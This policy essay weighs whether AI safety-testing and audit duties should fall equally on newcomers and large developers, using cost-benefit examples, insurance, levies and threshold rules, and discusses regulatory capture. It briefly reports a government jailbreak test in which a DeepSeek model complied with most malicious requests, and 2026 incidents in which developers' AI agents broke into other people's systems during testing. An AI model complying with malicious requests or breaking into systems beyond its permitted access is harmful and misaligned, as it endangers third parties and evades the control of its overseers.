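In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported on its tests of DeepSeek, a newcomer that publishes its models' weights. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The department also promotes American AI abroad, so it had an interest in this result. The same testers found DeepSeek's models less capable than the American ones, especially at programming and hacking. A newcomer can therefore have weaker safeguards than an established developer and still be less dangerous until its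 models catch up.

### Why the known incidents involve large companies

The companies that disclosed break-ins during testing in 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This is poor evidence that newcomers are safer, because a company that runs more tests has more chances to cause a break-in. Anthropic's review found about one break-in for every 47,000 test sessions. If break-ins happen at random, an equally careless start-up that ran 5,000 sessions would have about a 90 percent chance of causing none.

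The start-up would also be less likely to find out if it did cause an incident. Anthropic had the staff to search its logs, and a start-up without such staff could not rely on the victims to notice. Disclosure therefore depends on a company's size as well as its honesty, and a regulator that counted disclosed incidents per company would penalise the companies that search most thoroughly for them.

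### What the duties cost

People who write about the cost of AI rules mostly cite figures for other laws. Two of these figures concern the EU's AI Act. Laurer and colleagues estimated in 2021 that compliance could take up to 17 percent of the total cost of an AI system, but they were writing about the Commission's first draft, which had no rules for general-purpose models. Koh and colleagues (2024) gave a figure of up to €400,000 for some types of system. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites both figures and argues that software should take over compliance work, an argument that high costs for human experts support. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses the same figures to explain why firms look for ways around the Act.

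The two figures are far apart for a frontier model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that training a model with 10^26 FLOP costs around $100 million. Seventeen percent of that is $17 million, while €400,000 is less than half a percent of it.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, has used chatbots to estimate compliance costs. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* used ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, each prompted to act as a compliance officer. For a California rule on risk assessments, Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours of work in the first year, compared with the official estimate of 120. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* used four chatbots to estimate that a bill on automated decisions would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. These numbers deserve little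 weight, because chatbots have no time sheets to consult and the companies that make them have an interest in how lawmakers regulate AI. Official estimates may be too low, since an agency wants its own rule to look cheap.

Evidence on the EU's privacy law comes from real companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites one study in which technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 percent. In another, firms stored 26 percent less data, but their production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

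Nobody seems to have published an independent estimate of what testing and auditing cost a frontier developer, so the example below uses invented numbers.

### A duty that pays at any revenue

Suppose testing and an outside audit cost a developer $4 million a year and cut by a quarter the yearly chance of an accident causing $10 billion in damage. If the chance without these measures is 0.4 percent, requiring them lowers it to 0.3 percent and prevents $10 million of expected harm a year. The expected benefit exceeds the cost whenever the initial chance is above 0.16 percent, because a quarter of 0.16 percent of $10 billion is $4 million.

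This calculation does not depend on the developer's revenue. For the appliance makers, a rule had less benefit when a firm's sales were lower, so a small enough firm deserved an exemption. An AI model could cause the same accident before anyone has paid to use it.

The duty is a heavier burden for companies with less revenue and smaller budgets, taking 40 percent of a $10 million budget and 0.04 percent of a $10 billion one. This difference is a weak argument for exempting the smaller company, because a company with $10 million can't pay for a $100 million training run. A newcomer that does train a frontier model would spend 4 percent of the cost of one run on the duty.

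The small company is more likely to adapt someone else's model or build a modest one of its own. If its yearly chance of causing the accident is 0.02 percent, the duty would cost $4 million and prevent $500,000 of harm, and the company should be exempt because its work is fairly safe. But if a leaked technique lets it build a model as dangerous as the leaders' models, the duty is no less worthwhile because the company has little money.

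A newcomer's inexperience could raise its risk, while a weaker model could lower it. Suppose an established developer has a 0.3 percent chance of causing the accident. A newcomer that is twice as careless with an equally capable model has a 0.6 percent chance. If its model is weak enough to be only a tenth as dangerous, the chance falls to 0.06 percent, and the duty costs more than the harm it would prevent. A regulator would learn more about the risk from testing the model than from checking when the company started.

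### Companies that couldn't pay for the damage

A company that expected to pay for all the harm from an accident would pay for testing once the chance of an accident passed 0.16 percent. A judgment-proof company, which can't cover all the harm, has a higher threshold. It is 0.4 percent for the year-old laboratory from the earlier examples, which can lose no more than its $4 billion, and 8 percent for a start-up with $200 million. When the chance is between 0.16 percent and the company's own threshold, testing is worth doing for society, but the company has no financial reason to do it. This is a reason to pass a law requiring newcomers to test, even for a legislator who thinks liability is enough to make large companies do so.

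Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt, while OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if their investors put in more money. His figures date from 2025, when OpenAI was worth $300 billion. Bloomberg reported that by September 2026 it was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. That puts it closer to the four large companies, although a disaster that led to such a claim would also make investors less willing to fund it.

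Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, which gives him a reason to favour compulsory insurance, though he says that it didn't fund the research. His conclusion is less convenient for insurers than one might expect. He found that the industry's bigger problems are the race for market share, safety research that rivals can use without paying for it, and the damage that one company's disaster would do to the whole industry's reputation. He considered a lack of money a smaller problem, and thought that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. The bigger problems all affect large developers at least as much as newcomers, though overconfident founders are more of a problem at start-ups.

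He proposes compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophes, and would push the main developers into a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. Ordinary policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. He would also bar companies from using in-house insurers.

Insurance would be a heavier burden on a poor newcomer than the audit is. If the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss is 0.4 percent, a fair premium for full cover would be $40 million a year, or $30 million with the testing. The company would therefore have a reason to test, since spending $4 million would cut its premium by $10 million. But even the lower premium is three times the small company's entire budget, so it would have to close unless a public body covered part of the risk.

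### Who should pay

Whether a duty is worth its cost and who should pay that cost are separate questions. Suppose the small company has the leaked technique and a 0.4 percent chance of causing the accident. It makes $3 million a year before paying for testing, and its customers get value worth $50 million a year more than they pay. Without the duty, society gains $53 million and bears $40 million of expected harm, for a net benefit of $13 million. If the company has to pay for the testing and can't raise the money, it closes and the net benefit is zero. If the public pays for the testing, the expected harm falls to $30 million, and the net benefit after the $4 million cost is $19 million.

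The answer changes if the customers gain only $20 million. The company's harms then exceed its benefits by $17 million without testing and by $11 million with it, so public money would keep open a company that ought to close. Officials can't easily observe how much customers gain, which is a good reason to limit such help to a few years.

Developers would spend less in total if they shared one set of tests for dangerous capabilities. If each developer's $4 million consists of $3 million to design the tests and $1 million to run them, ten developers that each design their own tests spend $40 million. With a common set, they would spend $13 million. The government could collect the $13 million through a levy in proportion to training budgets. If nine developers had training budgets of $10 billion each and the tenth had $10 million, the tenth would pay about $1,400.

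If all developers took the same tests, they would all miss any risks the test designers overlooked, and companies could train their models to pass. A regulator could keep some tests secret and have a second team write its own.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes starting with government examiners because no healthy market for private verifiers exists yet. The examiners would have dedicated funding, and would test models and inspect companies' practices much as Federal Reserve staff supervise the largest banks. Accredited private verifiers could join later. In the last phase, each developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another, while federal staff kept doing a share of the work. A newcomer would benefit from the early phase because it would not have to compete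 with OpenAI and Google for the few good verifiers. The government-assigned verifier also matters, because a verifier that a developer chooses has a reason to please it.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) supports making companies pay for safety. In its mathematical model of AI developers and the firms that build on their models, audits and fines increase spending on safety without needing public funds. They also reduce the profits from using AI, which might slow its adoption. The paper leaves competition between unequal firms for later work, so it doesn't show how to divide the cost between new and established developers.

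### Four ways to write the rule

A hypothetical industry has five large developers, three rich newcomers and twenty small developers. The rich newcomers each spend $1.5 billion a year on research and have no sales. Each large developer and each rich newcomer has a 0.4 percent yearly chance of causing the $10 billion accident. Each small developer has a $10 million budget and a 0.04 percent yearly chance. The duty costs $4 million per company, as before. The table compares four rules.

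| Rule | Who must test | Cost | Harm prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same duty for everyone | all 28 | $112 million | $100 million | −$12 million |
| Exemption below $500 million in revenue | 5 large | $20 million | $50 million | +$30 million |
| Entry check that expires with a clean record | 23 newer | $92 million | $50 million | −$42 million |
| Duty above $1 billion in research spending | 5 large, 3 rich newcomers | $32 million | $80 million | +$48 million |

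The spending trigger does better here because of the risk assumed for small developers. If each of them had a 0.2 percent chance of causing the accident, the same duty for everyone would come out $68 million ahead and do better than the spending trigger. The two rules are again equal at a 0.16 percent chance, so the choice between them depends on how dangerous a cheap model can be.

**The same duty for everyone** covers every developer, and a firm can avoid it only by leaving the jurisdiction, but it is the worst of the four for small firms. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that high compliance costs could keep or drive companies that modify other firms' models out of the market, which would increase concentration. A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt the twenty small developers, giving the same result as the spending trigger.

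Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million saves the three rich newcomers $4 million each, or $12 million in total, but gives up $30 million of harm prevention. The exemption does almost nothing for competition, because $4 million is less than 0.3 percent of what each newcomer spends on research. A company could stay exempt by delaying its sales or using its best model only internally, but few would hold down their revenue just to save $4 million, unlike the French firms that stop growing at 49 employees.

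**An entry check that expires** is the rule regulators use for new truckers and banks. It suits AI badly if developers pass by having no disasters. If the estimated risk is one accident in 250 years, five years without an accident lower it only to one in 255. Each new model may also have abilities that the last one lacked. OpenAI and Anthropic would have finished any reasonable probation before 2026, so the check would not have covered the companies whose agents broke into other people's systems. The check also favours established developers, because a start-up could skip probation by selling itself to one of them.

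A single check before a company's first frontier training run makes more sense as an addition to a permanent duty. The check could cover whether test machines are isolated from the internet and whether thieves could copy the model's weights. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies kept earlier voluntary commitments best on measures such as watermarking and worst on the security of weights.

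**A threshold based on research spending** covers rich newcomers and exempts small developers. But research is hard to define, as with the data centre used for both websites and training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers could hide large parts of their work if the law let them leave out discarded versions of a model or repeated calculations. An investor might also give a start-up free computing instead of money, so the law would have to count that computing at market price.

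Compute thresholds raise the same difficulties, and more severely. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computing used for artificial training data, for a failed run that it restarts halfway, or for a model that keeps learning after release. A spending trigger avoids some of these questions, since the company pays for a failed run whether or not it counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at programming and almost certainly fell below 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's total spending would have exceeded $1 billion however small that model was.

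Thresholds based on computing power or training spending don't catch a small company that uses a leaked technique. ARI proposes a threshold that requires both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of training spending in the past year, and would have the regulator move to a definition based on what models can do. Until then, the regulator needs the power to test any model when there is specific evidence that it is dangerous, whoever made it.

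The cost-benefit test therefore supports equal duties for developers of equally dangerous models, with public tests or a levy to reduce the cost for newcomers. The evidence on newcomers' practice supports a one-off entry check, but not years of harsher treatment. American courts would probably uphold any of the four rules. An EU government would struggle to defend the revenue exemption, because it would have to explain why a well-funded newcomer's model needs less testing than an identical model from a company with more revenue.

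### Are large developers trying to keep rivals out?

Critics often accuse large AI companies of regulatory capture, which means steering regulation to serve the firms it is meant to control. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made this charge against Anthropic in October 2025. The motive is plausible because a rule that drives out rivals can protect a large developer's sales. If a developer with $10 billion in sales spent $4 million to follow a safety rule, and the rule drove out a rival that would have taken a thousandth of those sales, the developer would keep $10 million of revenue.

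Anthropic's record on California's SB 53 only weakly supports the charge that it backs safety rules to block start-ups. A California Assembly committee's analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter of the bill, while industry groups opposed it. But the law puts its main duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue, which includes Anthropic and excludes nearly every start-up. A company that wanted to block start-ups would have backed a licence or an audit for everyone. SB 53 may still help Anthropic against other large developers, because Anthropic already had a framework and they might have more to change.

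The accusation that established firms want strict rules to keep out newcomers doesn't fit other large companies well either. The Future of Life Institute reports that what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say publicly about safety diverges from their stance on legislation, and it recommends that OpenAI and Google DeepMind align their policy positions with their stated commitments. A company trying to keep out newcomers would be lobbying for strict rules. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each since published a blueprint for federal legislation, so this could change, and a legislator should check whether those plans would charge newcomers the same fixed fees as large companies.

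Proposals for a joint pause deserve more suspicion on this point. The largest developers have said they would slow down if their well-resourced competitors did so at the same time. Such a pause could make everyone safer, but it would also preserve the leaders' advantage while it lasted, particularly if its terms stopped newcomers from training models as large as the leaders' existing ones.

Capture can also happen after a law passes, when officials rely on the companies' experts to write the standards. ARI would let developers contribute evidence but leave the decisions to the regulator, and would not let safety margins fall below those of the previous cycle. This protects the public from weak standards but does less for newcomers, since the largest companies could still recommend tests that only they can afford to run. Funding the tests through a levy on training budgets would make that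 tactic less effective, because the large developers would then pay most of the cost of any tests they recommended.
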